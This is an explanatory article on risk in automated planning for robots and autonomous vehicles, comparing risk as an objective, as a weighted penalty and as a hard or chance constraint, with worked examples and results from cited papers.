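# Risk as an objective and as a hard constraint in planning for autonomous systems

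## Planning under uncertainty and the meaning of risk

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A robot, drone or driverless car plans under uncertainty when its actions do not always have the intended effect, because a wheel slips or a gust blows, or when its sensors do not show exactly where it is or what lies ahead. In many applications a bad plan only wastes time, but where the system shares roads, airspace or a factory floor with people, a bad plan can injure or kill someone. The planner must then determine how much danger to accept in exchange for speed, range or low cost.

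Eastwood, Alexander and Kelly (2016) proposed in *Safe Multi-objective Planning With A Posteriori Preferences*, a conference paper from the University of York, that a planner should represent risk separately from costs such as time and fuel. Their proposal builds on a standard model of sequential decisions and on the concept of risk used in safety engineering.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four components:

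- a set of states, S, which are the situations the world can be in ("at the loading bay, battery half full");
- a set of actions, A;
- a transition function, T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the system takes action a in state s;
- a reward for each action in each state, which Eastwood and colleagues replace with a cost, C(s, a), such as seconds or pounds.

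The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action but not on the earlier history.

A fixed list of moves is of little use to a robot whose wheels slip, so the solution to an MDP is a policy, π: a rule that gives an action for every situation the system may find itself in. The expected cost of following π from state s is the cost of the next step plus the average cost of everything after it:

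V(s) = C(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summed over all s′

An optimal policy makes V as small as possible. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, keeps the total finite when the process has no fixed end by giving later costs less weight. This is awkward for safety because, with γ = 0.95, an accident fifty steps ahead weighs less than 8 per cent of the same accident now. Eastwood and colleagues object that repeated discounting loses information about future objectives and that there is no clear guidance on how to set the factor. They use a variant of the model in which all costs are positive and the system can always take an action that ends the process.

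### Partial observation and beliefs

An MDP assumes that the system always knows its state. The partially observable version, or POMDP, drops that assumption. It adds a set of observations and a function O(z | s′, a), the probability of observing z after action a has led to state s′. In place of a known state the system keeps a belief, b: a probability distribution over the states the world may be in, given what the system has done and observed so far. After each action and observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

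b′(s′) = O(z | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(z | a, b), summed over all s

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O then weights each probability by how well the state fits the observation, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a robot in a corridor of four squares, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, and the robot recognises it on arrival; the other three squares look alike. A command to go east or west works with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot moves the opposite way. If a wall is in the way, it stays put. At the start the robot is equally likely to be in any square but the goal, so the belief is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). The robot goes east and does not see the goal. Before the observation counts, the predicted probabilities are:

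- square 1: 0.333 × 0.1 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.067, since the robot was in square 1 or 2 and the move failed;
- square 2: 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3, since it was in square 1 and the move worked;
- square 3: 0.333 × 0.9 + 0.333 × 0.1 = 0.333, from square 2 by success or from square 4 by failure;
- square 4: 0.333 × 0.9 = 0.3, since it was there already and the wall stopped it.

The robot would have recognised the goal, so the probability of square 3 drops to zero. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.667, and dividing each by that total gives the new belief (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), so the robot is probably at the east end.

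A POMDP policy maps beliefs to actions. It does not need the history, because a correctly computed belief already contains everything that past actions and observations can reveal about the present state. The model also treats gathering information as an action like any other. Stopping to look around is worth the resources it uses when better knowledge makes later steps safer or more efficient.

### Hazard and risk

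British safety regulation distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which everyday speech treats as near synonyms. *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) explains how it reaches its decisions, describes a hazard as a potential for harm and risk as the chance that the hazard will adversely affect someone or something of value in a specified way. The document still represents HSE's doctrine. In June 2025, HSE was moving its framework to web pages but did not intend to change the principles.

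The 2021 risk lexicon from OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, treats risk as a function of both the likelihood of harm and the level of the hazard, which covers the severity of the harm and the number of people it could reach. For example, a staircase is a hazard to a wheeled robot and to anyone below. The risk depends on how often the robot comes near the top step, how heavy it is and who is standing at the bottom.

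What counts as the hazard is partly a matter of choice. In HSE's example of a stored flammable substance, one could call the chemistry the true hazard, but HSE prefers to start from the storage because that leads to measures somebody can take, such as storing less or using a safer substance. In the York model, hazards are states, each with a severity, and a planner can avoid them.

Other fields define risk more broadly. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021), a survey of the control literature, adopts the international standards body's definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, under which a late parcel is also a risk. Eastwood and colleagues use the word to mean risk to human life and treat lateness as a matter of performance.

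### Three measures of risk

To compare policies, a planner needs a number for each one. Let Z be the harm done in one run of a policy. Z is random because the same policy can lead to different outcomes.

The simplest measure is the failure probability, the chance that the policy reaches a failure state between now and the end of the mission. If F is the set of failure states and N the last step,

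P(failure) = P(the state is in F at some step t ≤ N)

Expected harm brings in severity. It is the average over all possible runs ω, each weighted by its probability:

E(Z) = Σ P(ω) Z(ω)

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes. The user picks a fraction α, say the worst 1 per cent, and the measure is

CVaR(Z; α) = the smallest value, over all numbers w, of w + E(max(Z − w, 0)) ÷ α

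At α = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case.

Two prospects show how much the measures can differ. One is a certain loss of 1. The other is a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000, and otherwise no loss.

| Measure | Certain loss of 1 | One-in-a-million loss of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any loss | 1 | 0.000001 |
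| Probability of losing 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.000001 |
| CVaR, worst 1 per cent | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst one in a million | 1 | 1,000,000 |

The two options have the same expected value but different failure probabilities. The gamble is far less likely to fail if any loss counts as failure, but more likely to fail if only a large loss counts. CVaR ranks the gamble as worse at every α below 1.

Among a million typical runs of the gamble, the worst 10,000 contain one loss of 1,000,000 and 9,999 runs with no loss, so their average, the CVaR, is 100. The common description of CVaR as the mean of the losses above a percentile gives the wrong answer here, because the gamble's 99th percentile is zero and the losses above zero average a million. Wang and Chapman restrict that description to distributions that are continuous at the percentile; the formula holds without this condition. The percentile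 itself, called value at risk in finance, is a poor guide to rare disasters, because at the 1 per cent level it is 1 for the certain loss and 0 for the gamble.

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) doubt that a passenger would be satisfied to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. They also object to planning for the worst case, because a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between these two approaches. It also satisfies the six axioms they propose for a sensible risk measure, one of which is that the risk of running two robots together should be no greater than the sum of the risks of running each alone. They point out that a limit on failure probability suits yes-or-no events such as collisions but does not account for how severe outcomes are beyond the threshold.

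The choice between CVaR and failure probability matters more when the severity of harm varies. If the only harm in question is one death, so that Z is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, then CVaR equals p ÷ α, up to a ceiling of 1. Below the ceiling, it ranks policies exactly as the failure probability does. For a trader, however, the size of the cumulative loss matters, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses that case to show where CVaR is the more natural choice.

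Optimising CVaR also takes a lot of computation. The expected total cost of an MDP can be broken into steps, as the recursion for V shows, but optimising the CVaR of the total generally requires the planner to account for the history. Wang and Chapman report that, for a simulated stormwater system, their CVaR computation took 136 hours, while exponential utility, another risk-averse measure, took 10 minutes on the same 30 cores. They had not written the code for speed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

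In *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) avoid much of this computation by applying CVaR to the cost of each step, over the current belief, and then summing the steps. In the corridor example, the belief after the first move puts 0.1 on square 1. If that square now has an open stairwell, with a harm of 100 for standing there and none elsewhere, the expected harm is 10, which a planner might accept to save a little time, but the CVaR of the worst tenth is 100. Existing POMDP planners can use the method by changing only the cost calculation, and the paper's bounds on their sampling error do not loosen as α shrinks. However, the method guards only against uncertainty about where the system is now, and a small CVaR at each step is not the same as a small CVaR for the whole mission.

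### Objectives and constraints

Each of these measures can enter a planning problem in more than one place. A typical problem has the form

minimise J(π) subject to R(π) ≤ r

Here J is the objective. A lower J is always better, but no value of J rules a policy out. The condition on R is a hard constraint. The planner rejects any policy with R above r, however well it performs, and the constraint does not rank the policies that satisfy it. If R is risk, r is the risk limit.

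A soft constraint allows a policy to exceed the risk limit but adds a penalty for doing so. The planner minimises J(π) + λ max(0, R(π) − r), where λ is the penalty for each unit of risk above the limit r. If λ is £20 per unit, the planner will choose a policy three units over the limit if, before the penalty, it costs more than £60 less than the best policy within the limit.

"Hard" describes how the planner treats the limit, and a hard constraint on risk does not guarantee that any single run will be safe. A chance constraint requires the failure probability to stay at or below a stated number, such as one in a million, but a policy that satisfies it can still kill someone on its first mission. The same is true of an expected-cost constraint, which limits the average accumulated cost over all possible runs.

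### The York thesis

Eastwood and colleagues give risk both places at once and add a use for it after planning.

1. Risk is an objective. The cost of an action is a list with one entry per objective, and risk has its own entry beside performance, so that the planner looks for safer policies even where the limit does not require them.
2. Risk is a hard constraint on what counts as an "acceptably safe policy". A separate risk model supplies the estimate, and the planner's tree search leaves out actions that the model shows to be too dangerous.
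3. Risk remains in use when the search ends. The search returns a set of policies, and the final choice among them weighs risk against cost once more, by a rule based on the British principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

The paper argues for keeping risk separate because averaging it out, or merging it with other objectives, loses information that safety decisions need. It supports this only with that argument and a demonstration on a four-by-four grid with a cliff edge. The third part is the least developed. The paper works out how to choose a policy, but leaves to further work the fallbacks for a planner that cannot find a safe policy in time.

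### Five delivery plans

With two objectives, there is usually no single best policy. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front, and switching from one of them to another always worsens at least one objective.

In an invented example, a company has five plans for a delivery mission, each with a cost and an estimated risk of a fatality. The limit on this risk is 10 per million missions.

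| Plan | Fatality risk per million missions | Cost per mission |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | £100 |
| B | 2 | £97 |
| C | 3 | £85 |
| D | 9 | £84 |
| E | 12 | £30 |

All five plans lie on the Pareto front, since every step down the table lowers the cost and raises the risk.

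## What happens when risk is only an objective

Planning methods usually treat risk as either a constraint or a quantity to minimise, but not both. *Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) found this in every method it reviewed for planning and control of cars, underwater vehicles and indoor robots. A planner that only minimises risk still has to trade it against cost, most commonly by combining the two into a single score.

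### One reward with a penalty for failure

In the usual design, the system pays for the time and fuel it uses and pays a large extra penalty, K, if it reaches a failure state. If failure ends the run and the planner does not discount later costs, the expected total for a policy is

E(cost) + K × P(failure)

This is a weighted sum, J(π) + λR(π), in which the penalty K acts as the price of risk, λ.

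The same design is standard in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from trial runs, usually in simulation. *Constraints as Rewards*, a 2025 paper on robot learning, notes that practical reward functions are often weighted sums and that designers must tune both the terms and the weights. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, 2025) cites a walking robot whose reward had as many as 16 terms with 11 different weights.

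For the five delivery plans, suppose the price is £5 for each one-in-a-million chance of a death. That is £5 million per life, which Eastwood and colleagues mention as a possible ceiling on reasonable spending to save a life.

| Plan | Fatality risk per million missions | Cost | Risk at £5 per unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | £100 | £5 | £105 |
| B | 2 | £97 | £10 | £107 |
| C | 3 | £85 | £15 | £100 |
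| D | 9 | £84 | £45 | £129 |
| E | 12 | £30 | £60 | £90 |

The planner chooses plan E, although its risk of 12 exceeds the limit of 10. E costs £55 less than C, and at £5 per unit, its nine extra units of risk count for only £45. The score does not include the limit, so the planner can choose a plan that exceeds it.

### Plans that do not win at any price

A higher price makes the planner more cautious, but only in jumps. E has the lowest total when the price is below about £6.11, C when it is between about £6.11 and £7.50, and A when it is above £7.50.

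No price makes B or D the best option. B is better than A only if the price is below £3, and better than C only if it is above £12. D is better than C only if the price is below about 17p, and better than E only if it is above £18.

Plotting cost against risk shows why. All points with the same total lie on a straight line whose slope is set by the price. To minimise the total, the planner moves this line down and to the left until it touches the last available plan. That plan can never lie above the line joining two others. B and D both do: B costs £97 at a risk of 2, where the line from A to C is at £92.50, and D costs £84 at a risk of 9, where the line from C to E is at about £48. A Pareto front with such points is non-convex, and minimising a weighted sum never selects them, whatever the weights.

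A planner with a risk limit may need one of the missing plans. The cheapest plan with a risk of at most 10 is D, and if the limit were 2 it would be B. D may be a poor bargain, since it has three times the risk of C and saves £1, but it exactly solves the constrained problem, and the weighted sum cannot find it.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper on constraints in deep learning, gives an example in which the weighted sum misses almost the whole front. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, where cos x is about 0.87. The weighted sum is cos x + c sin x. If c is below 1, its minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and breaks the limit. If c is above 1, its minimum is at 0, where sin x is 0 and satisfies the limit, but cos x is 1, the worst possible objective value.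 At c = 1 the two ends tie. The front is a quarter circle that bulges away from the origin, so minimising a weighted sum can reach only its ends. The paper adds that a designer cannot check for such a bulge without knowing the front near the limit, which means solving the constrained problem first.

A penalty on the excess above the limit behaves differently, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt it from their criticism. In the delivery example only E exceeds 10, by two units, so a penalty of more than £27 per unit of excess makes D win. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constrained problem exactly only as its weight goes to infinity. Suppose each unit of excess risk saves £k, and the penalty for an excess of x is ρx². The net saving, kx − ρx², is greatest at x = k/(2ρ), so some excess remains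 however large ρ is. A penalty of ρx removes the excess once ρ is greater than k, but the designer then has to know k.

### The argument that risk cannot be averaged out

The York case for keeping risk separate rests on several premises, of unequal strength.

Two plans can have the same total score but different levels of risk. At £5 per unit of risk, a plan that cost £45 and had a risk of 12 would score £105, the same as plan A, even though one of these plans is well inside the risk limit and the other is outside it.

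The argument also assumes that a safety decision requires knowing a plan's risk separately from its weighted total. Someone has to compare the risk with the limit and judge whether reducing it further would be worth the cost, as the ALARP principle requires. The planner could report the risk of the plan it chose, which would show that plan E exceeds the limit, but the company would then have to reject E without having a replacement. To choose one, it needs the cost and risk of the alternatives, which a search that keeps only the best total has discarded.

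The claim that averaging hides rare disasters is weaker. An expected loss does hide them, and Wang and Chapman regard it as a key limitation that planning by expected cost considers only the mean. But Rigter (2022), in the Oxford thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, observes that expected value is a natural choice when a system will carry out the same policy many times, because the good and bad runs even out. A company that flies a hundred million missions under plan E should expect about 1,200 deaths, and the average describes that outcome well. Also, if every failure is equally severe, the failure probability is itself an average of a variable that is 1 when the run fails and 0 otherwise, so a limit on that probability averages over runs just as a weighted sum does.

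The York planner estimates outcomes from simulated runs, and rare events may not occur in any of them. The paper cites failure rates of between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per hour from an industrial safety standard. In its grid demonstration, the planner simulated 100,000 runs with a one-in-a-million chance of slipping. There was at most a 10 per cent chance that a fatal fall would appear in those runs, and the resulting plan took the shortest route, along the cliff edge. This is a serious defect, but a planner that kept risk as a separate objective and estimated it from the same runs would also have recorded a risk of zero. A weighted sum would avoid the problem if it used an accurate risk figure from another source. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence for a separate risk model than for a separate objective.

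### A matching price for every limit

Defenders of a single score have a better reply, which is that a limit and a price can be two ways of stating the same trade-off. The link between them is the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ(R(π) − r)

For a fixed weight λ ≥ 0, the term λr is the same for every policy, so the policy that minimises L also minimises the weighted sum. Let d(λ) be the minimum of L at that weight. Any policy within the limit has R(π) ≤ r, so its value of L is at most its cost, and d(λ) is at most the cost of the best permissible policy. The Lagrange multiplier is the weight that maximises d(λ). If d(λ) then equals the cost of the best permissible policy, there is no duality gap, and the multiplier gives the rate at which that cost would fall if the limit were slightly looser.

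With only the five plans and a limit of 10, there is a large gap between the peak of d(λ), about £42.22, and the £84 cost of D, the cheapest permissible plan. At prices below £6.11, d(λ) is 30 + 2λ, from plan E. Just above that price, it is 85 − 7λ, from plan C.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap disappears for a broad class of problems. Their theorem covers limits on expected discounted totals and requires bounded rewards, at least one policy that meets every limit with a margin, and policies that may choose actions at random. The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Any blend of two such descriptions belongs to some randomised policy, and the expected totals blend in the same proportions, so every point on a straight line between two points on the front is achievable.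 In the delivery example, a company willing to choose randomly between C and E could reach £42.22 at an average risk of exactly 10.

A second defence of the single scale comes from decision theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of one quantity, called utility. A hard limit violates one of those conditions, continuity, because a tiny increase in risk can turn an acceptable plan into one that no saving could make acceptable. On this view, if the decision-maker really values a life at £5 million, E is the right choice and the limit is a mistake.

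That reply is sound if the risk is priced correctly and everyone affected accepts the price. It is weaker when a regulator has set the limit, or when the people at risk are not the ones who save the £55. In those cases the company has no authority to exceed the limit to save money, whatever its utility function.

### What remains difficult about prices

Even the correct price may not lead to the correct policy. *ReLOAD* (2023), a paper on constrained reinforcement learning, calls the belief that it always will the "scalarization fallacy". An MDP with a single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, whereas the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. At a price of £6.11, C, E and every mixture of them have the same total, so a planner that minimises the total may return E and break the limit.

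*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a patrolling robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. The robot can do this by staying in a region or returning to base with equal probability, and by always moving from the base to a region chosen at random. Suppose the requirements are replaced by a reward of 1 for each step at the base and w for each step in either region. If w is below 1, the robot returns to base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the regions. If w is above 1, it settles in one region for good. If w is 1, every policy earns the same, so the reward doesn't favor one that meets the requirements. Giving the regions different weights only makes the robot neglect one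 of them. The paper's solution is to keep adjusting the weights while the robot operates.

The price also has to be found again for each problem. At £6.50 per unit, the planner chooses plan C, which is within the limit. If the cost of plan E then falls from £30 to £20, its total falls from £108 to £98. This is less than C's total of £104.50, so the planner switches to E, which breaks the limit, even though the price has not changed. Paternain and colleagues, whose theorem supplies the matching price, concede that tuning the weights by hand can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Eastwood and colleagues make the related complaint that an earlier robot-navigation planner's high penalty for entering hazardous states had no firm theoretical basis.

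It is also hard to tell from a score how much risk the designer accepted. Ramirez and colleagues stress the effect on accountability. An outsider can check whether a system meets a stated limit, and relaxing that limit is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. The designer can still measure the risk of the finished policy but has no stated limit to compare it with.

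### Enormous penalties and strict rankings

One response to an unsafe result is to raise the penalty until failures stop. Suppose the delivery company can also cancel the mission, which carries no risk but loses £150 of business. At any penalty above £50 per unit of risk, or £50 million per life, cancelling has the lowest total cost. A planner that minimises risk alone cancels the mission however much business is lost. The same problem arises in the York model, where a robot in a safe place minimises its risk by ending the process immediately.

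Very large weights also cause problems in training. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, a 2025 paper on reward design, notes that the program may neglect a final condition if the reward for meeting it is too low, while too high a reward can make the calculation unstable and outweigh the other objectives. It also notes that earlier penalty methods did not specify a range for the penalty.

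Ranking risk strictly above cost requires no price on risk. The planner first finds the lowest achievable risk, then uses cost only to choose among the policies that achieve it. It would choose A from the five plans even if A cost £1 million, because B carries one more unit of risk. When risk estimates are finely graded, exact ties are rare, so cost hardly ever matters.

Ties are more common with some measures of risk. Rigter showed that several policies in an MDP can share the best possible CVaR, and developed an algorithm that picks the one with the best expected value. These policies can perform differently outside the worst runs, so choosing among them this way recovers some performance without worsening CVaR. But ranking CVaR strictly first rules out a policy with slightly worse CVaR, even if it performs much better outside the worst runs.

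### Penalties and constraints in recent experiments

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that fixed weights are hard to set, but they do not show that every explicit constraint works better. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the six largest gave 75 per cent or more. A method that raises the weight when the average is below 70 per cent and lowers it when the average is above reached the target at 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. Its accuracy was 84 per cent, against 74 per cent for the closest fixed weight. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight.

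Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong trained a simulated 60-kilogram, four-legged robot that earned a reward for forward speed and had to keep its roll and pitch within 0.2 radians. Using a grid search, they found a fixed penalty that kept the robot within these limits for all but three of 25,000 time steps. Their own method changes the weights as the robot approaches a limit. When one angle is at half its limit and the other is at zero, speed has a weight of 0.75 and the penalty 0.25. When an angle reaches its limit, speed has no weight. This method produced almost no violations and earned up to 50 per cent more of the speed reward than the techniques they compared it with. It still uses a weighted sum, but the designer sets the limits and the method calculates the weights from them.

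Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) make the widest comparison in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a wheeled vehicle that had to stay in its lane and a quadrotor that had to fly a loop below a ceiling. In both tasks they made the target path cross the boundary, so following it closely conflicted with safety. They trained each method with ten random seeds and tested it on 1,000 runs per seed. The errors below are typical distances from the target path.

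| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low fixed penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| High fixed penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adaptive Lagrange multiplier | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Earlier hard filter | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
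| The authors' hard filter | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty was safe or nearly safe, but on the vehicle its tracking error was twice that of the low penalty. The adaptive multiplier and constrained policy optimisation are designed to limit an average accumulated cost, and both were much less safe than the high penalty. The hard filters replace any action that fails a safety condition with the nearest action that passes. Both filters kept every run safe, but the earlier one tracked the path less accurately than the high penalty did, so a hard constraint does not guarantee good performance either. The paper's own filter relies on a known, deterministic model of the motion, which a planner working under uncertainty does not have.

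*Learning When to Act*, a May 2026 paper on controllers that choose how long to wait between updates, isolates the effect of the penalty more closely. It applies the same one-step safety test in two ways, as an adaptive penalty in the reward and as an override that replaces unsafe actions. The override prevented all violations by construction. With the penalty, the violation rate on a quadrotor was 35.4 per cent for the best version saved during training and 59.35 per cent for the final one. On a pendulum, the final rate averaged 43.49 per cent with a standard deviation of 48.55 points, so safety varied widely between training runs.

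## What happens when risk is only a hard constraint

A planner can also minimise cost alone and reject every policy whose risk exceeds a limit. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes such a planner, designed with self-flying passenger aircraft in mind. In one example, a passenger wants to fly from Provincetown to Bedford within 30 minutes and spend five to ten of them over a scenic area. The chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone must be at most 0.001 per cent. The planner looks for the flight that meets these conditions at the lowest cost, measured in time or fuel.

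### Four kinds of limit

The passenger's limit applies to the probability of failure over the whole flight. Other planners limit different quantities. In the table below, F is the set of failure states, N is the last step and r is the risk limit. The function c measures harm or wear, and d is the most of either that may accumulate.

| Limit | Requirement |
|---|---|
| No violation in any run | The state is never in F, whatever disturbances occur |
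| Failure probability over the mission | P(the state is in F at some step t ≤ N) ≤ r |
| Failure probability per step | P(the state is in F at step t) ≤ r, for every t ≤ N |
| Expected cost | E(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)) ≤ d, summed over all steps |

The table generally runs from strictest to loosest. A policy that never fails meets any limit on failure probability. A policy that meets a mission-wide limit also meets the same limit at each step, since failing at step 40 is one way of failing during the mission. But a policy can meet the limit at every step and still exceed it over the whole mission. If a robot has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing at each of 100 steps, its chance of failing at some point is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

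How strict an expected-cost constraint is depends on the cost. If c only counts failures, and failure ends the run, the constraint is the same as a mission-wide limit. If the cost builds up, as wear on a motor does, the constraint is much looser. For example, a limit of 100 units on average wear allows a policy that causes 101 units of wear on 99 runs out of 100 and none on the other.

*Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (Alyassi and Khonji, 2023) also considers a limit on the probability that the accumulated cost exceeds d. One way to enforce this limit is to use Markov's inequality, by which the probability is at most the expected cost divided by d. To keep the probability below 1 per cent, the planner would have to keep the expected cost below d/100, which is usually far more cautious than necessary. A more exact method includes the accumulated cost in the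 state, so the policy can depend on it. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) likewise allows policies to depend on information about the run so far as well as the current state.

A limit that allows no violation may be impossible to meet. Ono and colleagues note that there is typically some chance of a disturbance large enough to push a vehicle out of the safe region. If the planner models wind as a normal distribution, which has no maximum, every flight has some probability of failure. Wang, Jasour and Williams argue in *Non-Gaussian Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Vehicles under Agent Uncertainty* (2020) that such a model is unrealistic for other road users, because physical laws limit how far they can move. A planner with firm bounds on every disturbance can rule out all violations, but it must prepare for the worst combination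 of disturbances, however unlikely.

### A hard limit on an estimate

Abraham Charnes and William Cooper introduced chance constraints in 1959. Control engineers do not always call them hard. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) contrast "hard worst-case constraints" with "soft chance constraints", because a chance constraint allows some runs to fail. The planner still applies the limit strictly, but to an estimated probability, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimate is.

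In an MDP with a manageable number of states, the planner can calculate the probability by working backwards from the end of the mission. Alyassi and Khonji use the recursion

ER(s) = f(s) + (1 − f(s)) Σ T(s′ | s, π(s)) ER(s′), summed over all s′

where f(s) is the chance of failing in state s and ER(s), the execution risk, is the chance of failing there or later. With a 1 per cent chance of failure in each of two successive states, the result is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or 1.99 per cent.

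The risk a planner computes also depends on which moments it checks. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) compares planners that apply a chance constraint only at discrete steps with a version that applies it continuously. Samples taken between steps showed that the discrete planners broke the constraint more often as the surroundings became more complex, and in the most constrained environment their satisfaction rate fell to zero. The continuous version still satisfied the constraint reliably.

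A guarantee may also be an average over many different missions. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) limits the failure probability for a robot whose exact response to commands is unknown, but that probability is taken over randomly drawn planning problems as well as the robot's behaviour. A planner could meet a 5 per cent limit by never failing on nine maps out of ten and failing half the time on the tenth, so the guarantee would give little protection to people who work in the building on the tenth map.

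### Dividing the limit among the steps

For a vehicle with a continuous position, the chance of failing at any point on a route is difficult to calculate, because it involves the joint distribution of all the positions along the way. Ono and colleagues avoid this with the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality:

P(failure at some step) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step N)

The planner gives each step a share of the limit, δₜ, and requires the shares to add up to no more than r. If the failure probability at every step is within its share, the mission is within the limit. Each share then translates into a safety margin. If the vehicle's sideways error is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the planned path must stay at least

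m(δ) = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

from the wall, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A smaller share requires a wider margin.

Ono and colleagues call dividing up the permitted risk "risk allocation" and explain it with a racing car that must finish as fast as possible with less than a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a wall. It is better to vary the car's margin than to keep it the same all the way round. The car should pass close to the wall at the corner, where this shortens the path, and stay well away on the straight, where a narrow margin saves no time.

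Suppose a similar car has a risk limit of 1 per cent over 100 steps, ten of them in a corner, and σ is 10 cm throughout. The planner can divide the limit equally, giving each step 0.01 per cent, or assign nine-tenths of it to the corner.

| Division of the 1 per cent | Corner, risk per step | Corner margin | Straight, risk per step | Straight margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.01% | 37 cm | 0.01% | 37 cm |
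| Mostly in the corner | 0.09% | 31 cm | 0.0011% | 42 cm |

Both divisions add up to 1 per cent, but the second lets the car cut the corner 6 cm closer. Taking nine times the risk gains only 6 cm because large errors are so rare under a normal distribution. Even if the planner allocated the entire 1 per cent to the corner, the margin there would still be about 31 cm.

The planner of Ono and colleagues adjusts the risk shares and the path together. If there are no obstacles and the time for each stage is fixed, this is a convex problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. Obstacles add a choice of which side to pass on, and a flexible schedule adds a choice of when to reach each goal. The planner searches these choices by branch and bound, which discards groups of options that provably contain nothing better than the best plan found so far.

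Many planners still divide the risk limit into fixed shares. Wang and colleagues divide it among time steps and nearby vehicles in advance, and *Free Final Time Adaptive Mesh Covariance Steering via Sequential Convex Programming* (2026) gives every constraint at every step an equal share. Barbosa and Löfberg instead optimise the shares together with the rule the vehicle uses to correct its course. They prepare a set of correction rules beforehand and approximate Φ⁻¹, so that off-the-shelf software can make both choices at once. Earlier methods alternated between optimising the shares and optimising the rule, with no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum.

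*Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) gives a measure of how much the allocation can matter.

In *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, the planner had to choose the largest constant input that kept a system's output from going over a limit. The total risk budget was the same in each test.

| Allocation of risk | Average input | Average violation probability |
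|---|---|---|
| More risk at later steps | 0.349 | 1.74% |
| Equal | 0.333 | 1.23% |
| More risk at earlier steps | 0.237 | 0.25% |

Allowing more risk at later steps instead of earlier ones increased the input by 47 per cent but increased the violation probability sevenfold. Two plans with the same nominal risk budget can therefore differ greatly in actual risk.

### Why the plans are too cautious

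The union bound counts a run once for each step at which it fails, so it is exact only if no run can fail at more than one step. In the racing example with equal shares, the true failure probability would be 1 per cent if the failures were mutually exclusive and 0.995 per cent if they were independent. If a single cause, such as a faulty steering sensor, produced a failure at every step or at none, the probability would be 0.01 per cent.

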